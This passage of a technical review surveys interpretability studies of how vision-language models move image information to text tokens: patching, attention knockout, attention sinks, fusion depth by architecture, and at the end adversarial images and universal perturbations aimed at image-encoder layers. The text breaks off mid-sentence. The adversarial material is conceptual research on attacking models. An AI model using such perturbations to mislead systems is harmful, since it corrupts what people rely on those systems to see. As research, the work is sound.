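In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Salazar, Frank and colleagues used partial swaps to compare three tasks: recognition (identifying an object), relations (judging where one object is relative to another) and localisation (judging where an object is in the picture). Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, and they repeated the key experiments on InternVL3.5-4B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and larger versions of Qwen3-VL.

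For each task they generated 400 pictures of coloured shapes on a three-by-three grid. The two pictures in a pair differed only in the shape, its position or its relation to a second shape in the centre. They also used existing sets of mostly natural images. For recognition, they paired pictures of different objects that shared a question, usually "What is the person holding?" For the other two tasks they mirrored each picture, which turns "left" into "right". They kept only pairs where the model answered correctly for both pictures.

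In a first test, they replaced the question's tokens at every layer with those from the other picture and left the image tokens alone. The last token could then read one answer from the image and a different one from the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the question's tokens:

| Task | Pictures | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
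| Recognition | Natural | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Relations | Shapes | 98.0 | 79.5 | 100.0 |
| Relations | Natural | 91.4 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| Localisation | Shapes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Natural | 89.9 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

Swaps at single layers also showed that recognition follows the direct pathway and relations follow the text-mediated one. For recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B, replacing the image tokens changed the answer through most of the network, while replacing the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. For relations, the image tokens mattered first, then the question's tokens starting in the intermediate layers, and finally the last token.

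In localisation tasks, the answer came from the image tokens when the picture was a single shape on a white background, but mostly from the question's tokens when it was a natural image. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a cluttered scene the model must pick out the right object before it can give its location. LLaVA-1.5 used the text-mediated pathway, through the question's tokens, for both kinds of picture.

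The wording of the prompt can also change the pathway. In the experiments above, the prompt asked for a single word. When it listed the possible answers instead, swapping the question's tokens in the middle layers began to affect recognition. The listed options give the model text positions where it can store a match with the picture, as in Zhang's experiments. Listing the answers did not change the dominant pathway for the other two tasks, and neither did paraphrasing the questions.

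The "direct pathway" may not be entirely direct. Salazar and colleagues never swapped the markers that separate the question from the last token. These markers can also attend to the image and could pass information on to the last token. The late effect of the image tokens still shows that recognition doesn't depend on an earlier transfer to the question.

### Noise images and blocked attention

Salazar and colleagues then tested whether the question's tokens could supply the answer on their own. They gave the model an image of random noise and inserted, at every layer, the question's hidden states from a run with the real picture. In a separate experiment, they used attention knockout at all layers to block either the last token or the question from attending to the image. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B, with the effects of blocking in percentage points:

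| Task | Pictures | Accuracy with noise image | Last token blocked from image | Question blocked from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Shapes | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Natural | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relations | Shapes | 100.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relations | Natural | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Localisation | Shapes | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localisation | Natural | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

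The question's tokens thus contain enough information to recognise an object, even though swapping them between two real pictures had almost no effect. For the location of a shape, accuracy with the noise image was 100%, but the restoration score was only 0.08. The model's top-scoring word was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, which was not a valid answer. Accuracy counts only the top-scoring valid answer, so it shows that the location information survived even though the model no longer gave its normal answer. Even with the real pictures, "center" came first 184 times.

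The recognition results show why the choice of experiment matters. Attention knockout tests whether a route is *necessary*, and the direct pathway wasn't, since blocking it did not hurt performance. Paired swaps test which route the model *uses* when both are open, and it used the direct pathway almost every time. Patching into a noise image tests whether a route is *sufficient*, and the route through the question's tokens was. A researcher who saw only the knockout result could easily conclude, wrongly, that the last token never reads the image.

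Salazar and colleagues interpret the results as rerouting, in which the model switches to the text-mediated pathway when the direct one fails. Another possibility is that both routes are always active and one is stronger, which would produce the recognition results without any switch. Suppose "brown" scores 8 logits higher than "black", with 6 of those logits coming from the image tokens and 2 from the question's tokens. After the question's tokens are swapped, "brown" still leads by 6 − 2 = 4 logits. If these are the only two candidates, "black" has a probability of about 0.02, and the restoration score is close to zero. With a noise image, the question's 2 logits alone give "brown" a probability of 0.88. Blocking either route alone also leaves the answer unchanged.

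A score based on logits could detect the weaker contribution. In the example, the logit difference is 8 for one picture and −8 for the other, so a fall from 8 to 4 gives a score of 0.25. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses logit differences in this way. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses log-probabilities of whole answers and, unlike Salazar and colleagues, doesn't restrict scores to between 0 and 1.

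Using noise to search for important components raises a similar problem. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time. If restoring a component brings back the correct answer, that component can carry the information, but it may contribute little when the image is intact.

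### Why blocking the question breaks LLaVA

LLaVA-1.5's results don't fit the idea that the two routes are interchangeable. When Salazar and colleagues blocked its question tokens from attending to the image, accuracy at recognising shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same score it got without an image. Blocking the last token from attending to the image lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. Yet in the swap experiments, LLaVA's recognition had followed the direct pathway, as in the other models.

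A likely explanation is that paired swaps detect only information that differs between the two pictures. The question's tokens might need to carry the information that there is an image, or that it contains a single shape, before the last token retrieves the details. That information is the same for a circle and a square, so swapping it changes nothing, while blocking removes it. This could also be why, in the blocking experiment by Kaduri and colleagues, InternVL2-76B replied that it could not describe images. When a swap has no effect, the content of the swapped tokens therefore does not differ between the pictures, but the model may still depend on those tokens.

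### Earlier disagreements about the route

The two pathways explain much of the conflict between Neo, who found that information is read directly from an object's patches, and Zhang, who found that image information reaches the last token through the question. Neo and colleagues studied object recognition. Several of Zhang's question types listed two options or asked for a comparison, and another tested localisation in natural scenes. In Salazar's experiments, all of these features of Zhang's questions favour the text-mediated pathway.

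But Zhang's main evidence against the direct pathway was that blocking it did little harm. Blocking it also did little harm to recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B, even though swaps pointed to the direct pathway there. Zhang's conclusion is plausible for these questions mainly because swaps on similar tasks agree with it. Salazar and colleagues used Neo's own questions and supported the direct pathway, but blocking it didn't reduce Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy. This may differ from Neo's result because the direct pathway was harder to replace in Neo's experiment, or because Neo's measure was more sensitive.

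A second disagreement concerns spatial questions. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped hidden states between photographs and their mirror images and asked the model whether one object was to the left or right of another. Swapping the hidden states of image tokens affected the answer in the early layers, and swapping those of text tokens affected it after the middle layers. Swapping those of the words for the objects mattered only in a narrow band of layers in between. This would be expected if the model attaches a location to an object word such as "dog" and then computes the relation at later text positions.

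Kang and colleagues tested this by extracting an object's location as a vector. They placed many objects at each point of a four-by-four grid, recorded the hidden state at the object's name, and averaged out what was specific to the object. They then added the resulting vectors to the hidden states at object names, using real photographs as input. In the median of 11 models, this reversed the preference between the correct answer and its opposite in about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5%. This comparison is essential because the vectors were scaled to five times the length of the hidden state. The gap is evidence that the text tokens carry location information.

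Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, instead found that the answer depended on the image tokens until late in the network. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square next to a named one. In one example, the original answer is red, the leftmost square, and the other picture's answer is black, the rightmost. They replaced only the last token's hidden state, using a second run with different colours and a different direction in the question:

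| Layer of the swap | Answer | What the last token holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red, as before | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue, the rightmost square in the original picture | The position to look up |
| 23–27 | Black, the other picture's answer | The colour itself |

Because no one had asked for the rightmost square of the original picture, the blue answer implies that the swap transferred "rightmost" without a colour. The last token then looked up the colour at that position, at a relative depth of about 0.8.

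The position information also extended beyond the objects. Cui and colleagues swapped the left and right squares' tokens between pictures, keeping the colours but exchanging the positions. Replacing only the squares did not reliably change the answer, but replacing the whole vertical strip around each square did, at every layer up to 24. The image encoder had apparently encoded the layout in the background as well. When they removed this layout information from the image vectors, accuracy dropped but stayed above chance, and swapping the squares alone changed the answer in layers 11 to 20. The backbone had encoded the order separately, so there is redundancy within the image tokens as well as between pathways.

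Salazar and colleagues explain the two studies' differing results by their tasks. Kang asked for a relation, while Cui asked for a colour, which is closer to recognition. This explanation is probably right about the final step, but Cui's question also contains a relation. A model could work out "rightmost" through the question's tokens and then read "blue" directly from the image. The swaps at the last token don't show how information about position reached that token, so a single answer may well use both pathways.

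### Moving image states to earlier layers

The same technique can move hidden states between layers of a single run. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, used it to study why models do better on text than on images. They built five tasks, each with an image version and a text version, such as counting objects in a picture or in a list of words. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, solved 99.2% of arithmetic problems presented as text but 67.6% when they were presented as images.

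The researchers first looked for the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserved most of a model's performance on each version. On average, the sets for text and images shared only 18% of their components. The components working at the question's tokens and at the last token could still be swapped between the two versions with little loss in performance, but those processing the picture or the list could not. The remaining difference therefore seemed to lie in how the models process the image tokens before information from them reaches the question's tokens.

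Nikankin and colleagues also found that image tokens became more similar to the matching text in later layers, after image information had already moved into the question tokens. So they ran each picture once, recorded the image tokens' states in a late layer, and ran it again with those states inserted in an earlier layer. In Gemma-3-12B, moving states from around layer 36 to around layer 5 gave the best result for counting. Across Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap to text.

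The gains varied by task. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points at judging the mood of a scene, but Qwen2-VL improved by only 0.3 points at recalling facts about people and landmarks. These figures also come from the best combination of layers found in a search that, as described, covers up to 585 combinations for a 28-layer model. Some of the tests had only a few hundred pictures, so picking the best of so many combinations would produce some improvement by luck. On 3,000 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark, where luck should matter less, the best settings still added 3.2 to 4.6 points, so at least part of the effect is probably real.

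It is less clear that resemblance to text causes the improvement. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues moved hidden states in the text versions in the same way, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases, so extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But late image tokens may also contain better visual information, because each patch has had more layers to gather information from the others. The LatentLens results also weaken the idea that image tokens become text-like only near the end.

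### Moving image states to later layers

Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026), in *Process then Retrieve*, moved states in the opposite direction. They asked how many objects were in a picture, recorded hidden states in layers 2 to 4, and inserted them in the last three layers. They measured the change in the model's output with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

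Here $P$ is the distribution over the next word without the swap, and $Q$ is the distribution after it. The divergence is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are identical, and about 0.2 if the probability of an almost certain word falls to 0.82.

| Model | Layers | Image tokens moved | Text tokens moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 18 | 0.20 | 34.23 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 28 | 0.01 | 11.36 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 42 | 0.28 | 40.89 |

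Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that image tokens are ready to use from the start and change little, while the model first processes the text and retrieves the image information near the end. The experiment supports much less than this, because the text group included the last token. The swap therefore replaced an almost finished answer with a state from the beginning of the network, which would have caused a collapse regardless of what the question's tokens contributed.

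The small effect of the image tokens is just as ambiguous. If the model has already moved the image information elsewhere, almost anything could replace the image tokens in the last three layers without changing the answer. For counting, *Getting to the Point* (2026) found that image tokens from a different picture changed the answer in the early and middle layers but not in the final ones. Shanbhag and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by also inserting another picture's tokens in the last three layers. If the divergence stayed near 0.2, it would not measure how stable the image tokens are.

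The paper's own results also count against late retrieval. Moving early image states to the middle of PaliGemma-3B produced a divergence of 0.89, over four times as high as moving them to the end. In PaliGemma2-10B, moving text states from layers 18 to 22 into the last four layers lowered the correct answer's logit by only 0.21, compared with 16.7 for states from layers 2 to 6. Much of the information needed for the answer was therefore already at the text positions about halfway through the model.

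The two studies don't conflict. Nikankin and colleagues changed image tokens while information was still passing from them to the question tokens, when better information could still help, whereas Shanbhag and colleagues changed them after most of that transfer was over. The image tokens can improve considerably between layers 5 and 36, and replacing them at the end can still make little difference.

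The attention masks differ too, but they are unlikely to explain the results. Shanbhag and colleagues found that image tokens attended to text in the PaliGemma models but not in Qwen2-VL, yet moving image states to the end had little effect in either family. Both studies also used a Qwen2-VL model, though of different sizes.

### Choosing between the picture and prior knowledge

When an image contradicts what the model learned in training, the processing at the last token determines which of the two the answer follows. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where this happens. They assembled 3,049 examples of such conflicts, such as an image of the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. They gave the model each image and question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it.

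Six models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families favoured the right answer under both instructions in only 14.7% of cases on average. This was too few for patching, so Li and colleagues first trained the models on one type of question, which raised the figure to 52.7%. They then copied the last token's attention outputs from the run with one instruction to the run with the other. In every model, copying these outputs in a limited band of middle to upper layers was enough to change which source the answer followed. The widest band was layers 10 to 21 in Qwen3.5-4B.

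The picture was the same in both runs, so the swap added no new image information and only changed what the model did with the information it had. This band therefore doesn't mark where image and text first come together. The training might also have moved the band, since it altered the attention modules in every layer. But the original models seem to have a similar mechanism, although they use it unreliably. When Li and colleagues steered them with a single direction learned from the trained models, without any instruction in the prompt, the success rate rose from 14.7% to 37.7%, while random directions lowered it to 5.9%.

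The models failed even though their image tokens contained the needed information. Li and colleagues trained a decoder, using only ordinary photographs, to redraw pictures from the final-layer image tokens of three unmodified models. They then gave it tokens from pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Human judges counted the altered number of legs in 93% to 98% of the redrawn pictures, though the models had scored close to zero on the same images.

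## How the fusion depth changes with architecture

Most of the evidence comes from concatenation models, and other designs could plausibly fuse image and text at other depths. Zhu and Wu compared three concatenation models (Cambrian and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, with Vicuna and Mistral backbones) with three native multimodal models (SOLO, EVE and SAIL). They concluded that text changes first and vision later in the concatenation models, while both start changing early in the native ones.

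### Centred kernel alignment

Like the information imbalance, their main measure, *centred kernel alignment* or CKA, tests whether two sets of hidden states arrange the same examples in the same way. For each set, it builds a table of how similar every pair of examples is, after subtracting the average. It then compares the two tables, $K$ and $L$:

$$\text{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

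A value of 1 means that the tables are identical except for scale, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. Rotating or rescaling all the vectors in one set does not change the value.

Suppose each hidden state is a single number. The image states for a brown dog, a black dog and a car are 3, 3 and 0, and the caption states are 2, 1 and 0. Subtracting the averages gives (1, 1, −2) and (1, 0, −1). With one number per example, CKA is the squared correlation, which here is 3²/(6 × 2) = 0.75. If a later layer changes the caption states to 2, 0 and 1, the car's caption state lies between those of the two dogs, and CKA falls to 0.

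Zhu and Wu used 10,000 image-text pairs and, at every layer, averaged each pair's image tokens and text tokens separately. In a check on 5,000 pairs, Cambrian's CKA between image and text was 0.43 at layer 1, 0.34 at layer 15 and 0.74 at layer 30. The high value near the end fits Palacios and colleagues' finding that LLaVA's image tokens match whole captions best in the late layers.

Zhu and Wu compared the image states at each layer with those at the input, and did the same for text, to find out which side was changing. In the concatenation models, the text states changed early and then settled, while the image states kept their original arrangement through the shallow layers and changed more noticeably later. In the native models, the image states changed much sooner.

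The number of directions needed to capture 70% of the variation in the image states stayed low in Cambrian until the middle-to-deep layers, but started rising earlier in EVE.

These measurements track changes in the tokens, but not all of that change is fusion. A language model's early layers have to add context to text tokens even when there is no image, so running the same texts without images would show how much of the early change depends on vision. Under a causal mask, image tokens that precede the text cannot attend to it, so their late change cannot be an adaptation to the text.

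EVE, a native model, has no image encoder, so its early layers have to do the visual processing that CLIP does for LLaVA-NeXT. Its image states would therefore change early even if no information passed between image and text.

### Noise in early and late layers

Zhu and Wu then added random noise to the hidden states in either the early layers (0 to 7) or the late ones (16 to 32), and measured accuracy on MMBench:

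| Model | Type | No noise | Early noise | Late noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Vicuna | Concatenation | 66.5 | 53.1 | 46.7 |
| LLaVA-Mistral | Concatenation | 66.5 | 53.4 | 47.0 |
| Cambrian | Concatenation | 75.9 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| SAIL | Native | 70.1 | 49.5 | 58.6 |
| EVE | Native | 52.3 | 29.9 | 38.6 |
| SOLO | Native | 67.7 | 43.6 | 56.8 |

Every concatenation model lost more accuracy to late noise, and every native model lost more to early noise. But the late range covers 17 layers and the early range only 8. In LLaVA-Vicuna, early noise cost 13.4 points, or 1.7 per layer, and late noise cost 19.8 points, or 1.2 per layer. By this rough correction, the early layers are the more sensitive ones in all six models. (It is rough because damage from several layers need not add up.)

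The comparison between the two families is more reliable, because all six models had noise added to the same layers. Early noise lowered the native models' scores by 21 to 24 points and the concatenation models' scores by 9 to 13. Late noise lowered the native models' scores by 11 to 14 points and the concatenation models' scores by 18 to 20.

Even this difference may not come from fusion. Zhu and Wu do not state how strong the noise was or whether they scaled it to the hidden states. Noise of a fixed size would barely disturb the very long image vectors that Krojer and colleagues found in concatenation models. The noise also disrupts processing that involves only the image or only the text. Adding it to image tokens alone, and separately to text-only questions, would help separate these effects.

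The families also differ in training, and Zhu and Wu acknowledge that they could not hold every factor fixed. They tested three models of each type, so the pattern is less likely to come from one unusual model, but they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

### Attention sinks

Zhu and Wu also looked at attention in layers 8 to 15. In all five models they compared, image tokens gave a larger share of their attention to text than text tokens gave to the image. (They left out SAIL because its design restricts attention from image to text.) In the concatenation models, the image tokens concentrated this attention on a few text tokens. The normalised entropy of the attention (0 if one token gets all of it, 1 if all tokens get the same amount) was between 0.05 and 0.19 in these models, compared with 0.30 in SOLO and 0.50 in EVE. Zhu and Wu take this concentration as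 a sign that the visual processing relies on a small set of text "anchors".

If the image comes before the question or caption, these anchors can only be a start marker or template text, such as a system prompt. The image tokens may attend to the anchors simply because the anchors are attention sinks.

Attention sinks, the tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever their content, exist because the weights have to add up to one. A head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere. The first tokens are a convenient place because every later position can attend to them. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, showed how much a text-only model depends on them. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing:

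| Tokens that Llama-2-13B could attend to | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The most recent 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the most recent 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the most recent 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their meaning. The first token can't contain information about the rest of the prompt, because under a causal mask it attends only to itself. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let it attend to the whole prompt at a single layer. It then received less attention, and tokens with content received more.

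Vision-language models inherit these sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) studied ten such models. In the seven that do not restrict most layers to nearby tokens, a single text position received about 40% to 65% of the question's attention. Some image tokens also acted as sinks, depending largely on the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and image sinks received 2% of the attention to the image in one and 24% in the other. Differences in attention between Zhu and Wu's two model families could therefore come from their language models.

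The mask also lowers the entropy. Suppose a prompt has 60 text tokens but only 5 come before the image. Even if the image tokens spread their attention evenly over those 5, the normalised entropy is ln 5/ln 60 = 0.39. A model with less template text before the image would get a lower value even if it processed everything the same way.

Zhu and Wu excluded special tokens, which should remove the start marker. But Xiao and colleagues found that language models often use several of the first positions as attention sinks, even when those positions hold ordinary words, so excluding special tokens probably does not remove all the sinks.

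When Zhu and Wu masked the text tokens that received concentrated attention, scores on POPE, the test for invented objects, fell by 43 to 50 points in the concatenation models and by 31 to 35 in EVE and SOLO. They interpret this as evidence that these tokens act as anchors. But a text-only model also breaks down when it loses its attention sinks, so the drop does not show that the image tokens were getting useful information from the text. The attention results are therefore weak evidence for a difference in fusion. The earlier change in native models' image states is better supported, though it may be ordinary visual processing.

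### Reading text inside images

Architecture might also affect when a model can use words that appear in a picture. In *Where Vision Becomes Text*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) copied photographs containing signs, labels or screens and painted over the text in the copies. They recorded how the hidden states differed between each original and its copy, then found the directions along which these differences varied most. At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation.

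They then removed the top $N$ directions $p_i$ from the hidden state of every token at a chosen layer, and tested whether the model could still read the text:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (h \cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

For example, removing the direction (0, 0, 1) from the state (2, 1, 3) leaves (2, 1, 0).

On everyday scenes, the intervention did the most damage near the middle of Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, which use the DeepStack design and receive image features at several early layers. In Phi-4 and InternVL3.5-4B, which receive the image only at the input, the damage peaked at a relative depth of 0.06 to 0.25. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the early layers of a DeepStack model combine the incoming features, which delays reading.

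The pattern changed when they applied the same directions to other kinds of text. The table gives the relative depth of the most damaging layer:

| Model | Image enters | Everyday scenes | Mixed text (OCRBench) | Infographics (InfoVQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | At several layers | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | At several layers | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4 | At the input | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
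| InternVL3.5-4B | At the input | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.49 |

On infographics, InternVL peaked near the middle and Qwen3-VL-4B near the start, the reverse of the result for scenes. Steinberg and Gal say that the type of text moves the peak within a band set by the architecture, but a range from 0.11 to 0.83 in one model is too wide for that. Qwen3-VL-2B also peaked near the end every time, despite its DeepStack design. (Phi-4's result on OCRBench means little, since its largest drop was only 4 points.)

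InternVL's early peak on scenes may not be specific to reading either. Removing one direction at layer 2 cut its reading accuracy by 68 points, but also cut its score on a spatial reasoning test from 69.2 to 25.0, so the intervention seems to have damaged the image tokens in general. When Steinberg and Gal instead removed five directions from each of layers 19 to 22, reading fell by 73.2 points, while spatial reasoning fell only to 65.5 and counting hardly changed. This suggests that InternVL, too, has a middle stage, at a relative depth of 0.53 to 0.61, where text from the image can be separated from other visual information.

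The intervention also does not identify a single step of fusion, because it affects both image and text positions, including the words of the answer as the model generates them. A drop at an early layer could come from the image tokens, while a drop at a late layer could mean that the model can no longer produce the word it has read.

### One design, opposite roles

Du and colleagues directly tested how DeepStack models use their entry points and found evidence against the proposed reason for the delay. They gave the input layer and the later entry points different versions of the same photograph, one original and one with an object recoloured from red to blue, and asked for the object's colour. In Qwen3-VL-8B, recolouring the object only at the input changed 81 of 124 answers, while recolouring it only at the later entry points changed none. In the original DeepStack model, recolouring it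 only at the input changed 6 of 128 answers, while recolouring it only at the later entry points changed 80.

When Du and colleagues lowered the resolution of document images at every entry point, the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B fell by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Restoring the sharp features at the later entry points recovered at most 0.03. These models' ability to read documents therefore depends mainly on what arrives at the input, as it must in InternVL. The later features still have some effect, since they influenced colour judgements more when the researchers degraded the image at the input. They could also have shaped the model during training. But two models with the same basic design can use their entry points in opposite ways, so the architecture alone is not enough to predict where a model's visual information comes from.

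### The narrow gate

The most distinctive feature of some native models is the position through which image information passes. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3 with four models built on pre-trained language models, including LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Chameleon and Emu3 learned from images and text from the start and can generate both, which is a stricter definition of "native" than Zhu and Wu's.

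In all of these models, a marker after the picture shows where the image ends. Serra and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the text from attending either to this single marker or to all the image tokens before it:

| Model | Task | Nothing blocked | End marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Questions (VQAv2) | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | Captions (COCO) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
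| Emu3 | Questions (VQAv2) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | Captions (COCO) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Questions (VQAv2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Captions (COCO) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking the end-of-image marker reduced performance more than blocking all the image tokens. The marker comes after the image, so it can collect information from all the image tokens and pass it on to the text. Emu3 also relies on the marker for captions, but when answering questions it lost more accuracy when the image tokens were blocked than when the marker was, so the marker is not the only route by which image information reaches the text.

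Swapping the marker's hidden state between pictures of different animals, each followed by the prompt "This animal is a", gives an estimate of the depth. The swap began to change the answer strongly at a relative depth of about 0.3. At its most effective, it made the swapped-in animal more likely than the original in about 90% of cases in Chameleon and 75% in Emu3, but it had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision. Swaps at shallower layers probably had less effect because the marker had not yet collected enough information from the picture, so later layers could still add information about the original animal. Because the swap worked after that depth, information must still have been passing from the marker to the text there. Transfer to the text in Chameleon and Emu3 therefore takes place largely after a relative depth of 0.3, no earlier than in many concatenation models.

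Attention alone would have been a poor guide to this. In Chameleon-7B, the marker received 40% to 50% of the text's attention to the image in layers 2 to 6, where swaps still had little effect. In the middle and late layers, most of the text's attention to the image went to the last image token, which contained almost no information about the animal's class. The 32nd image token also received heavy attention, but the scores did not change when the researchers blocked it, as one would expect of an attention sink.

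In Chameleon, transfer also took place without much alignment between image and text states. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.10 at every layer, while in LLaVA-OneVision it rose to 0.5. Chameleon's low similarity fits the earlier logit-lens results, in which its image tokens rarely resembled words.

Serra and colleagues believe the gate results from a combination of training on both modalities from scratch, learning to generate images, and using an encoder that captures local visual detail instead of meaning. Generating images is not enough by itself, since Janus and VILA-U can do it and have no such gate. Further training can also weaken the gate. After brief additional training with the marker masked, Chameleon and Emu3 learned to pass image information through other tokens, and blocking the marker then did little harm.

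### When the image enters through cross-attention

Llama-3.2-Vision-90B has a cross-attention layer after every four ordinary layers, so its text tokens could take in the image almost anywhere in the network. Its developers trained the visual parts without changing the weights of the language model. In an appendix, Palacios and colleagues tested which of its cross-attention layers matter by switching off the others. Scores are percentages of the full model's score, averaged over several benchmarks:

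| Range of layers | Only cross-attention inside the range | Only cross-attention outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 10–65 | 103.5 | 39.5 |
| 15–65 | 99.8 | 44.6 |

The model has 100 layers, so the second range covers about half of its 20 cross-attention layers. The two halves contain nearly the same number of these layers, unlike the ranges in the noise test, so the large gap must come from their position. The averages for 15–65 are less exact because some results for the outer layers are missing. The outer layers may contribute almost nothing. As a rough comparison, LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps 48% of its average score on a wider set of benchmarks when it gets no image.

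Here the text could access the image from the first few layers, but the model did not need it there. This matches the middle-layer results for concatenation models. However, the range of 0.15 to 0.65 is broad, and narrower tests might find that only part of it matters.

### Comparing the depths

The table below combines these results with the layer-skipping results for three concatenation models. Its rows use different measures, so a lower number in one row does not by itself mean earlier fusion. The three concatenation models that Palacios and colleagues tested with the same method already range from 0.25 to 0.44, and the narrow gate opens within that range. The current evidence that architectures differ in how image information reaches the text is therefore stronger than the evidence that they differ consistently in fusion depth.

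| Model | How the image enters | Measure | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Concatenation | Most harmful layers to skip | About 0.25 | Palacios and colleagues |
| InternVL2-8B | Concatenation | Most harmful layers to skip | About 0.38 | Palacios and colleagues |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | Concatenation | Most harmful layers to skip | About 0.44 | Palacios and colleagues |
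| LLaVA-NeXT, Cambrian | Concatenation | Image states change arrangement (CKA) | Mostly after 0.25 | Zhu and Wu |
| SOLO, EVE, SAIL | Native | Image states change arrangement (CKA) | Clearly by 0.25 | Zhu and Wu |
| Phi-4 | Concatenation | Removing text directions, everyday scenes | 0.09–0.28 | Steinberg and Gal |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Concatenation | Removing text directions, everyday scenes | 0.06–0.08 | Steinberg and Gal |
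| Qwen3-VL-4B | DeepStack | Removing text directions, everyday scenes | 0.44–0.56 | Steinberg and Gal |
| Chameleon, Emu3 | Native | Swapping the end-of-image marker | From about 0.3 | Serra and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | Cross-attention | Keeping only some cross-attention layers | 0.15–0.65 | Palacios and colleagues |

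## What adversarial images show about vulnerable layers

An *adversarial image* is a picture with a small, deliberately chosen change to its pixels that makes a model give a wrong answer. For example, a person may still see a brown dog on a lawn, while the model describes a truck. According to Jain, Arık and Thakur's survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), such a change first distorts the image encoder's output, and the error then passes into the stage where the model combines image and text. Several studies have looked for the layers most vulnerable to these changes, but those layers are not necessarily where image and text merge.

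### Following a small change through the layers

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that random noise of the same size as an adversarial change usually does little harm, because its effects mostly cancel out. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 100. If the directions are random, the score typically moves by about 1.

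To follow the effect, researchers run the original and the altered picture with the same question and compare the hidden states. Any difference must come from the pixels. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measure the difference $d_k$ at layer $k$ and its growth $A_k$ from one layer to the next (leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero):

$$d_k = \frac{\lVert z_k(x') - z_k(x)\rVert_2^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}$$

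Here $z_k(x)$ and $z_k(x')$ are the layer's activations for the original and altered pictures, and $D_k$ is the number of values in each. If the difference grows from 0.01 to 0.02, then to 0.40 and 0.60, the growth factors are 2, 20 and 1.5, so most of the growth happens in the second step.

### The middle of the image encoder

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models*, studied *universal perturbations*, single patterns of pixel changes that mislead a model on many different pictures. They made separate patterns aimed at the early, middle and late layers of the image encoder, and one aimed at all of them. Then they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's final hidden states with and without each pattern, so a lower score means a stronger effect. These are the results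 for patterns aimed at the value vectors (the content that attention copies), when the models had to name the main object in a picture:

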